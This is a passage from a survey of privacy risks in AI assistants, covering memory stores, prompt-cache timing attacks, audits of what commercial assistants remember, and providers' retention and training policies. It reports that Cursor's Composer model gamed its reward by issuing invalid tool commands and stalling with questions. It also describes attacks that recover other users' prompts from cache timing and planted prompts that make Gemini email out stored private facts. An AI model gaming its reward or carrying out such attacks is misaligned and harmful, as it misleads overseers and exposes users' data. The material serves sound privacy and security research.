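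Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, also had a model assess the notes before they entered the context. This reduced failures overall but made the assistant miss more chances to personalise its answers. When a note contradicted the evidence in front of the model, changing how the program presented the note barely helped. With every treatment that kept the conflicting note, the model was misled in at least 82% of cases, compared with none when it had no memory.

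*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler change, which leaves every note in the context but groups the notes under headings such as health, work and family. The best version lowered the cross-domain failure rate on PersistBench by an average of 8.8 percentage points without making models overlook helpful notes more often. On average, models still failed in more than 40% of cases, and they still received every stored fact about the user.

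### Letting notes expire

Expiry limits how much a store can hold. If an assistant saves five notes a day and deletes each one after 30 days, it never holds more than 150, however many years the user stays. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, the violation rate of the short-term design stayed flat, which suggests that expiry would help, although they did not test deletion dates directly. But the assistant would also forget lasting facts, such as an allergy, unless the user repeated them or the operator made exceptions.

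Merging notes into a summary can keep facts past their expiry date. Suppose the program summarises a month of notes on the 29th day and gives the summary a new date. The facts in it then last another 30 days, and if they enter the next summary too, they may never disappear. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive this way in material derived from it. To prevent this, the program would have to record the sources of every summary and delete or rewrite the summary when its oldest source expires.

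## Attacks and audits on shared prompt caches

Like a memory store, a prompt cache persists after the episode that created it. Reusing the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them should not change the answer, so the cache gives the solver no information about its users. But the answer arrives sooner, and if several users share a cache, one of them can use response times to find out what another has sent.

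### How a fast reply gives away someone else's text

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one user who asks a chatbot to act as an IT expert and explain how to install Windows, and another who sends the same request about Linux. The server can reuse its results from the first request for everything before the word "Linux", but not from that word on, because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

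Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, describes how common serving programs find the matching part:

1. The program splits a request into blocks, often of 16 tokens each.
2. It computes a label for each block with a *hash function* H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The first label is h₀ = H(block 0), and each later one is hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, block j). A label therefore identifies a block together with everything before it.
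3. It stores each block's keys and values under its label.
4. When a new request arrives, the program computes the labels in the same way and looks them up in order. It reuses the stored results until a label is missing, then computes the rest.

In Addagada's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, reusing 2,119 tokens cut the wait for the answer's first token from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds.

Suppose a law firm uploads a draft merger agreement to a summarising service, and a rival who has obtained a copy uploads it two minutes later. The service normally takes three seconds to start on a document of that length, but this time it starts after one. The rival can conclude that someone else has just sent the same document. The delay doesn't reveal who sent it, but the rival may be able to guess if only a few firms use the service.

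Confirming a guess like this is much easier than discovering unknown text. Addagada calculates that someone who knew nothing about a 16-token block would have to try about 10⁸³ combinations, because the block matches only if all 16 tokens are right. But many business prompts follow a template, such as a request for the transactions on a numbered account. Someone who knows the template can check one account number with a single request, whatever the block size.

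### Attacks in the laboratory

Wu and colleagues attacked a server that ran Meta's Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on one graphics processor. They used their own language model to suggest likely next words, then identified correct guesses from the order of the replies. The serving program, SGLang, gave priority to requests whose openings matched the most cached text, so it answered a correct guess before the wrong ones.

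The attack recovered all or part of the user's details in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the template, and all or part of the prompt in 95% when the attacker had no prior knowledge. Without prior knowledge, the attacker fully recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions, but only 56 of 180 online marketplace prompts, which contained typos and unusual symbols. In one case, the attacker needed 60 requests to recover the gender, age, weight and height that a user had entered in a fitness template. The attack recovered less text with more than about 200 simulated users, because their requests pushed older entries out of memory.

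In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used response times to recover the hidden instructions that a developer had given a chatbot. Their attacker was on the same local network and learned what to guess from a large collection of similar instructions. The attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, using about 111 queries per token, but it usually recovered only a fragment of a prompt. Even for the more successful half of the 200 prompts, it recovered about 12 tokens on average and 81 at most.

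They had more practical success with whole documents. They built a summarising service on the Chinese company DeepSeek's commercial interface, which sent all users' requests through the developer's single account. By timing the replies, an attacker who had copies of 200 documents could tell which of them another test user had uploaded, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false alarm rate. The documents were at least 12,000 tokens long, so reusing the cache saved a lot of time.

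### Which commercial services shared caches

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for these repeated prompts with 250 for new random letters, which could not match anything in the cache. They reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. By changing which accounts sent the prompts, they could tell whether a cache served one user, one organisation or everyone.

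Gu and colleagues detected prompt caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to a model that converts text into numbers for searching. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as documented. After Gu and colleagues reported the results to the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the audit was published.

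A timing test can miss a cache. DeepSeek reported in its replies that it had reused text, but Gu and colleagues found no difference in speed with their 5,000-token prompts. Song and colleagues found a clear difference with longer documents. Gu's team also failed to recover unknown text from the commercial services, because they could not reliably detect one extra cached token and because every guess entered the cache, which spoiled repeat measurements.

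Cache separation between a provider's customers can fail when they reach the provider through an intermediary. OpenRouter, for example, forwards its customers' requests to many providers through its own accounts. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that in late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches separate when customers contacted them directly. Through OpenRouter, customers could reuse one another's cached text at all three providers, with a hit rate of 100% at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter the keys to their own provider accounts.

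Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025, but *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) still found it the following summer. Of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, 12 allowed one account to detect another's cached text. One did not on the route tested, and the rest gave no clear result or were not tested. Five open-source programs for running services like OpenRouter had the same weakness when customers shared a provider account, and none gave each customer a separate account by default.

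Many providers state in each reply how many input tokens came from the cache, so Sun and colleagues did not need to measure time. On one route, they used these counts to recover eight planted words in a row, each from four known options. Recovering these 16 bits took 258 requests, including checks. With 2,048 options for each word, the same procedure would take about 98,000 requests.

### Timing on a busy server

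Most laboratory attacks ran on quiet machines, where small differences in speed are easy to see. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this timing signal on a server that real people were using. With no added load, the cached request was faster than the uncached one in 79% of comparisons. With two programs sending extra requests, this fell to 63%, where chance would give 50%. The gap between the average times shrank from 0.78 to 0.21 standard deviations. Adding more programs made little difference. The signal also weakened sharply on a larger system with two processors. Two small tests with SGLang were inconclusive.

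The success rates from quiet machines therefore probably overstate what an attacker could achieve against a busy service. But Abu Bakar does not regard load as a defence, because an attacker can repeat the measurement. If each independent comparison is right 63% of the time, a majority vote over nine of them is right about 80% of the time. Load also doesn't hide the token counts that providers report. In Fahey's tests of Groq through OpenRouter, the timing was too noisy to prove sharing, but the counts revealed it.

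### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user. How much reuse this prevents depends on how much text different users have in common. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that in one collection of long chats, the reuse rate was 31% within a user's own requests and 9% between users. In a collection of prompts for many different tasks, the rates were 0% and 63%, so separate caches would eliminate all reuse. A cache for each organisation allows more reuse, but an employee could then probe for what colleagues, including the chief executive, have sent.

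An intermediary may be unable to give each customer a separate cache. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, and allows 100 workspaces per organisation. An intermediary with one account and 101 customers would have to put at least two customers in the same cache.

Chu and colleagues propose SafeKV, a system that shares only text that seems harmless. It treats every new block as private until a series of checks clears it. Simple rules check for items such as phone numbers, a small model checks for less obvious personal details, and a larger model examines doubtful cases. If a block's pattern of reuse later looks like probing, SafeKV makes it private again. Abu Bakar cites an average success rate of over 94% against attacks.

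Addagada's method instead ties cache labels to the user. The server derives a secret number from each user's identity and includes it when computing the first label. Every later label depends on the first, so two users' labels never match, even if they send identical text. To keep some of the savings, the server can add the secret number only where the private part of the prompt begins. All users then share the cached standard instructions at the start, and nobody can detect another user's text after that point. Addagada has tested the defence only in simulation.

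Sun and colleagues studied a similar split using 5,713 requests based on real conversations. The split raised the modelled cost by 1.7 to 2.5%, whereas separating everything made processing 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive. For services that put the same long instructions before every request, the split is the best of these options because it doesn't rely on a program to recognise private text. But the operator has to mark the boundary correctly, and none of the providers Sun and colleagues tested let customers enforce such a split.

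The group that devised the attack on reply order later designed a more selective defence, *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The server withholds only the sensitive words and shares the passages around them, even when those passages appear at different places in a new prompt. In tests, attempts to infer the missing words from the shared text recovered 2.2% of them exactly and 6.4% in meaning. Any sensitive words that the detector misses remain exposed.

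| Defence | What users can still share | Reported effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | Nothing | First token arrives 2–39% later than with full sharing |
| Sharing blocks that pass a privacy check | Blocks judged harmless | Up to 41% less first-token overhead than with separate caches |
| Labels tied to the user from the first private block | The standard opening | Keeps an estimated 93% of the time saved by sharing |
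| Sharing everything except sensitive words | Most of the text | First token arrives up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing |

These figures come from different models and prompts, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Addagada, for example, assumes a shared opening of 2,000 tokens and a private part of 119, and the estimate drops to 63% if the shared opening is 1,500 tokens.

An operator could also disguise the timing. In *Mirage* (2026), private text stays in the shared cache, and the server alters the timing of its replies once it detects a pattern of probing. Chu and colleagues object to simpler versions that delay every fast reply, because hiding the difference would require making cached requests nearly as slow as the slowest uncached ones, which would remove most of the benefit of caching for users.

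### Caches that match by meaning

A *semantic cache* stores finished answers instead of keys and values. When a new request is close enough in meaning to an earlier one, the program returns the earlier answer without running the model. The reply can arrive in milliseconds instead of seconds, so a match is easy to detect. An attacker does not need to know the exact words of the earlier request.

Song and colleagues tested this in a local semantic cache with requests for a meeting agenda about a named patient's treatment. One probe detected 81.4% of the requests that combined a particular name with a particular illness, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. With five probes, the false alarm rate was 15.2% for requests about the same person with a different illness, and 6.2% for requests about a different person with the same illness. A match was therefore better evidence of the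 person than of the illness.

Adding a secret number to the label does not protect a semantic cache because, as Addagada points out, the requests remain just as similar to each other. The operator has to search each user's stored requests separately. Song and colleagues suggest removing personal details before comparing requests, which added about 4% to the processing time in early tests.

Semantic caches also create a more direct risk. If the stored agenda includes the patient's name, anyone who receives it can read the name without measuring anything.

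### What lasts after the request

The earlier bound on what answers can reveal about past queries treats every cache as part of the solver's state. But with exact prefix reuse, the cache has almost no effect on the answer, because the stored numbers are the ones the model would have computed again. Gu and colleagues did find differences of around one part in 10,000 or less in the numbers returned by OpenAI's search model, perhaps because the cache stored numbers less precisely. Reusing passages in a new position, as CachePrune does, can alter answers slightly more. A semantic cache can return an answer written for somebody else.

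With an ordinary prompt cache, other users therefore gain the knowledge, not the solver. It builds up only if someone keeps probing and records the results, and the work this takes depends on how long the cache lasts. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, counted from the start of the request that last wrote or read the entry. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* gives slightly longer limits for its Azure service, and OpenAI announced the same limits as Microsoft's when it introduced the feature.

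OpenAI now appears to keep cached material for longer. *Prompt caching*, a guide from APIYI, a company that resells access to models, dates the change to 29 May 2026 and says it applies to GPT-5.1 and later models, except for customers with a zero-retention agreement. In the OpenAI forum thread *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, a user complained that the longer period was the only option for GPT-5.5. The lifetimes below for Google and DeepSeek come from Chu and colleagues' 2025 comparison.

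| Provider | How long an unused entry lasts | Who can reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes, or 1 hour for an extra charge | One workspace |
| Microsoft Azure | Usually 5–10 minutes and at most 1 hour, with a longer option | One subscription |
| OpenAI | Originally the same as Azure, now reportedly 24 hours for newer models | One organisation |
| Google Gemini | 1 hour by default | No sharing between customers found in Sun and colleagues' valid tests |
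| DeepSeek | Hours to days | One user, in Gu and colleagues' 2024 test |

Suppose the law firm's rival wants to know whenever anyone sends the merger agreement. If entries last five minutes, the rival has to check about 288 times a day to avoid missing one. Checking more often would not help, because the rival would find the copy left by its previous check. If entries last 24 hours, one check a day is enough, but it shows only that someone sent the agreement during the past day. After a year of daily checks, the rival would have a record of every day someone was working on the deal, even though the cache never held more than a day's requests.

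## Audits of what commercial assistants remember

The memory features of commercial assistants are meant to keep facts about users for as long as they use the product, whereas a prompt cache usually keeps a user's text for minutes or hours, and only to save time. Outsiders cannot inspect these memory stores, so researchers have had to infer what they contain.

### Two ways to study a closed product

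Some researchers ask people to donate their chat histories. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of their data. The downloaded file used to include an entry each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so researchers could match each memory with the message that prompted it. Donated histories show what a product kept about real people in ordinary use. Researchers cannot see anything the company leaves out of the file, and they have no independent record of the donors' lives to check the memories against.

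Other researchers open accounts for invented users, mention made-up facts in conversation and then question the assistant to see which facts it kept. Because they know every fact in advance, they can detect when the assistant knows something that isn't listed on the page where users view their memories. They can also delete everything and ask again. But they pack an invented user's chats with personal facts, so the results don't show how much an assistant stores about a typical person.

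Researchers have so far used both methods to find out what assistants store, but not to test whether an assistant's knowledge of a person becomes more accurate over months. That would require recording what an assistant remembers about the same person at several points and checking each record against the facts.

### What ChatGPT saved about real people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from the donated histories of 80 ChatGPT users. They searched the messages behind these entries for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found a request in only 84 cases (4%). ChatGPT saved the rest without a detected request. The search would miss unusually worded requests, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 4%.

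GPT-4o then labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing the law's more sensitive "special category" data, such as health information. About a third of the participants had health information in their memories. At the time, OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information on its own initiative. But 7% of the 2,050 entries is about 143, and users had requested only 84 entries of any kind, so at least about 59 sensitive entries had no detected request. This assumes that the labels are right, and in a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about personal data only 74% of the time.

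The model labelled 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. But the category was broad, and 73% of the psychological entries concerned desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% mentioned emotions. ChatGPT therefore mostly kept information likely to stay true for some time, which is also the most useful for building a lasting profile.

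Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure measures word overlap with text that included ChatGPT's own earlier notes as well as the user's messages. With the messages in the current conversation alone, the overlap was 63%. In a better test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others were guesses, such as a note that a user liked Nirvana after the user had asked for "bands like Nirvana".

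That guess also suggests a weakness in the remedy that Dash and colleagues propose, a program that makes queries less personal before the user sends them. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. But an assistant that infers a taste in music from a request for similar bands could also infer cannabis use from that general question. Human annotators found almost all of the rewritten queries more private, and about nine in ten still led to useful answers. However, the researchers tested only about 36 queries and did not check whether ChatGPT saved less.

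The donors were not typical users. They came from the recruitment site Prolific, nearly all lived in the United States or Europe, and 58 of the 80 were men. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT.

### Health details in memory

Zaman and Hoque (2026) found a similar rate of automatic saving in a larger study of different countries, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Users had asked for only 4.6% of the updates, even counting requests in several languages and requests with spelling mistakes. ChatGPT made the other 95.4% automatically.

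These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post that introduced a new memory system. According to the post, the older saved memories relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. The help page that Dash and colleagues consulted in January fit their findings better, since it said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

In Zaman and Hoque's study, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 41% of the memory updates as health disclosures, but it also scored 82% of all updates as containing no personal health data, so at least 1,600 updates must have received both labels. Most of the supposed disclosures were details such as age or occupation, which the model counted as context for a medical question. Without these details and notes about diet, exercise and sleep, the share falls to about 8%. Judging by Dash and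 colleagues' labels, about 4% of entries in their study contain health information, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than in their headline figures.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. This can happen, as in one example, reworded to protect the user, where ChatGPT had recorded a dry cough and an evening fever as if they were lasting facts about the person. But their totals do not show that memory favours risky details. About 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory updates received one of the two highest risk scores, and symptoms made up 4% of the health disclosures in memory, compared with 16% in conversations.

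Both studies describe ChatGPT's older memory system. The new one combines information from many chats in the background and revises it over time. For example, a note about a planned trip to Singapore becomes a note that the trip took place. By September 2026, users saw a summary by default instead of a list of entries, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find memory entries in the downloaded files. Researchers cannot repeat these studies on the new system unless OpenAI restores the entries to those files.

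### Five assistants and two invented people

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people and gave each one 83 attributes, including income, medical conditions, immigration status and drug use. They chose unusual values where possible, so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. A program then played these people in ordinary conversations, mentioning the facts while asking for help with tasks such as writing an email. The researchers ran about 3,800 sessions in total.

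To find out what the assistants had stored, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They then checked the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered about the user, and asked about each attribute in turn. The table shows the percentage of the 83 attributes that each method revealed. The total for Replika is calculated from the reported average.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of these |
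|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | About 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Average | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% | 48.9% |

The memory pages showed users 20.7% of all the attributes, about 21 percentage points less than the specific questions revealed. That was a little over two fifths of everything the researchers found. The paper's summary can be read as saying that users see only about 20% of what the assistants store, or that they see 20% less than the assistants store, but neither reading matches the table.

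Even the figures in the last column may be too low. When the researchers asked Copilot directly for one user's date of birth, it answered that it did not have the date, but it then gave the date in response to a manipulative prompt. The figures could also be too high. Jarin and colleagues do not report testing a control account that had never been given the facts, so some correct answers could be guesses about common attributes such as gender.

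OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes the memory summary that users see as a high-level view that may leave out details. Anthropic promises more in its 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, which says that users can read everything Claude remembers in a list of short files. In the audit, questioning Claude revealed five attributes that were missing from its memory page. However, the researchers may have tested the older version of Claude's memory, which kept a summary and updated it once a day.

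Text that a user pastes into a chat can also lead an assistant to store more. Jarin and colleagues pasted in emails and documents containing personal facts and phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the text. This raised the share of attributes stored from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, in ordinary conversation, but it stored half of them with pasted text. Replika stored fewer attributes overall with pasted text than in ordinary conversation.

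Claude still handled health information more cautiously than ChatGPT, agreeing to save 3% of the health facts in the pasted text, compared with 80% for ChatGPT. This fits the policy in Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which says Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health or religion unless the user turns on a setting that allows it. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. OpenAI's current page instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

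### When the assistant sends an email

A stored fact can also reach other people. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that would send emails by itself. On an account that had stored facts from pasted text, they ran prompts that an attacker might plant or a user might send by accident. They counted a leak only if the email contained a fact that was not in the current conversation.

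Gemini leaked the fact in question in 31.9% of attempts. Of the 83 attributes, 59 appeared in at least one email, including a home address and details of a miscarriage. Identifiers leaked less often, at a rate of 10%. In the laboratory tests of memory stores, models had also put private facts into messages where they did not belong, but here a commercial product sent them. The prompts were designed to bring these facts out, so the 31.9% figure does not show how often Gemini's ordinary emails reveal something private.

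### Deleting what an assistant remembers

Deleting a conversation often doesn't delete the memories saved from it. OpenAI tells users that a saved memory stays when they delete the chat it came from. Anthropic says the same of Claude's current system. Under the older one, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from memory within 24 hours. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says that deleting a chat also deletes the related activity. The audit is consistent with OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements, since all the figures in the table above come from accounts whose chats the researchers had already deleted.

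Jarin and colleagues next deleted the saved memories too, waited 48 hours and asked about each attribute again. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the right fact. The "before" figures for Replika are again calculated from the averages.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
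| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | About 21% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Deletion worked well for Claude but much less well for ChatGPT, which could still reveal that one user had ulcerative colitis, a detail too specific to be a likely guess. The result conflicts with OpenAI's statement that deleting a saved memory prevents ChatGPT from using it to personalise later answers.

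Delay could explain part of the conflict. OpenAI says that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, so a test after 48 hours can't show whether deletion failed or was just slow. The company was also starting to move free users to the new memory system around the time of the audit. If the test accounts had already switched, deleting the list of saved memories might not have cleared the separate summary.

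Gemini's results also suggest a delay in deletion. Its option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers could only delete the chats, as they had done before the first test. Yet the share of answers that revealed a fact fell from 10.3% to zero in the accounts with ordinary chats. Some of what looked like hidden memory in the first test may have been deleted conversations that Google had not yet cleared. Copilot's results differed so much between the two kinds of account that one pair of tests is not enough to judge its deletion controls.

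To remove a fact from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in the summary, other chats, uploaded files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original in place. Turning memory off does not delete old chats, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

It is easier to stop an assistant from saving a memory in the first place. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats do not add to memory, but they are optional. Memory is on by default for individual Claude users, and Gemini's memory of past chats is also on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. A user who wants to keep a question about a blood test out of memory has to know about these settings before asking it.

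## Records of how providers retain and train on conversations

A question that a user keeps out of an assistant's memory still reaches the operator's logs. The operator may keep the conversation for weeks or years, let staff read it, and train a later model on it. Outsiders cannot observe this, so most of the evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves. Privacy policies describe what companies allow themselves to do, but rarely how often they do it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding program, has published one of the fullest accounts of a working retraining loop.

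### Cursor's retraining loops

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains the model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

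The calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Rolling out a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which means the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

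In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. The company converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result for serious declines. It can ship a new version as often as every five hours. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%.

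Composer also found ways to game the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Staff noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

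Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that each trick a model tries reveals a problem that developers can fix. This holds for tricks that annoy users or show up in Cursor's monitoring. The argument is less reassuring about tricks that please people, like those Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to use to win approval from gullible simulated users.

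A reward carries few bits, but the prompts contain users' code, and an update to all the weights can store far more information than a 26-byte update. Neither of Cursor's posts mentions adding noise to protect privacy or capping how much one person contributes, and neither reports a test of whether the models retained anyone's code. A daily user could influence hundreds of versions of the model. Cursor is also exploring models tailored to particular organisations, which would increase each person's share of the training data.

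Live feedback supplies only part of Composer's training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions, in which the model never trains on the same prompt twice. Under its 2025 terms, Cursor promised not to train on the code of users who turned on a setting called Privacy Mode, but it could store and train on the prompts, code snippets and editing actions of users who had it off. The two posts do not give the share of users who contribute data for training.

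### Training defaults for consumers and businesses

Large chatbot companies publish less about their training loops, but their policies set out which conversations they may use. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chat window, and their comparison marks its default as "not specified".

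The table combines the companies' more recent pages with the Stanford study. The entries for Meta and some of Google's periods date from 2025.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the training setting is on | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the setting is on |
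| Google | Yes, if the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Meta | Yes, with no clear way to opt out | As long as Meta considers necessary |

Anthropic trained on consumer chats only with explicit permission until it changed its terms in 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept the new terms. After that date, they had to choose a training setting to continue using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a choice, while King and colleagues count it as training by default. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes Anthropic as the last major provider to stop asking permission before training on users' chats.

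The opt-outs also differ in whether they cover past conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that new conversations will not be used for training after a user opts out. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that earlier chats will also be excluded from future training, but that data will remain in finished models and in training runs that have already started. If a user allows training, Anthropic can also use old chats that the user resumes, so one new message can make months of earlier conversation available for training.

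Some kinds of data have their own settings. Opting out of training in ChatGPT does not change the separate control for training on full coding environments in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Google trains on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out. Meta also uses conversations with its assistant to personalise content and advertising across its services, though it excludes topics including health, politics and religion from advertising. Meta therefore learns more about a user even if no later language model learns anything from the conversations.

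Providers usually exclude business customers' data from training by default, unlike consumers' data. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its developer interface unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic makes a similar promise for its commercial products. Google publishes separate commitments for business, education and public sector customers. King and colleagues object that this creates two tiers of privacy, since paying organisations automatically receive protection that consumers have to request or cannot get.

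Companies may remove personal details from chats before training on them, but outsiders have little way to check how well they do it. In 2025, only Microsoft's policies listed the kinds of detail it removes, such as names and phone numbers. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. King told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders do not know what companies remove or how they clean the data. Her study cites reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

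*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers' privacy policies had become substantially longer, required college-level reading ability and remained highly vague. Product launches and regulators' actions prompted most of the changes.

### Feedback and safety review

If a user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to that feedback, even if the user has opted out of training. The OpenAI page that now describes this exception did not mention it in the version of 13 March 2026, although the practice may be older than the wording. Google makes a similar exception, according to its Gemini notice as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents.

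In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic likewise says that when a user rates an answer, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Someone who rates the fiftieth answer in a chat about an illness therefore also shares the previous 49. The company first separates the feedback from the user's account and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. This makes it harder to connect one person's episodes, but a single long conversation may be enough to identify them.

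Safety review creates another exception. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It may also use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, whatever the user's training setting. Under Google's notice of May 2026, human reviewers may still see chats when Keep Activity is off, to help protect Google, its users and the public. Under its notice of March 2025, Google disconnected chats that reviewers had seen from the user's account and stored them separately for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals. If activity was off, Google kept chats for up to 72 hours.

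For business customers, safety monitoring has come into conflict with resets. Some customers had *zero data retention* agreements, under which Anthropic did not normally store their prompts or answers, though it still kept the results of its safety checks. From 9 June 2026, the company required these customers to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A monitor with no record of earlier requests would miss this pattern, but the same kind of record lets an operator build up a picture of an innocent user.

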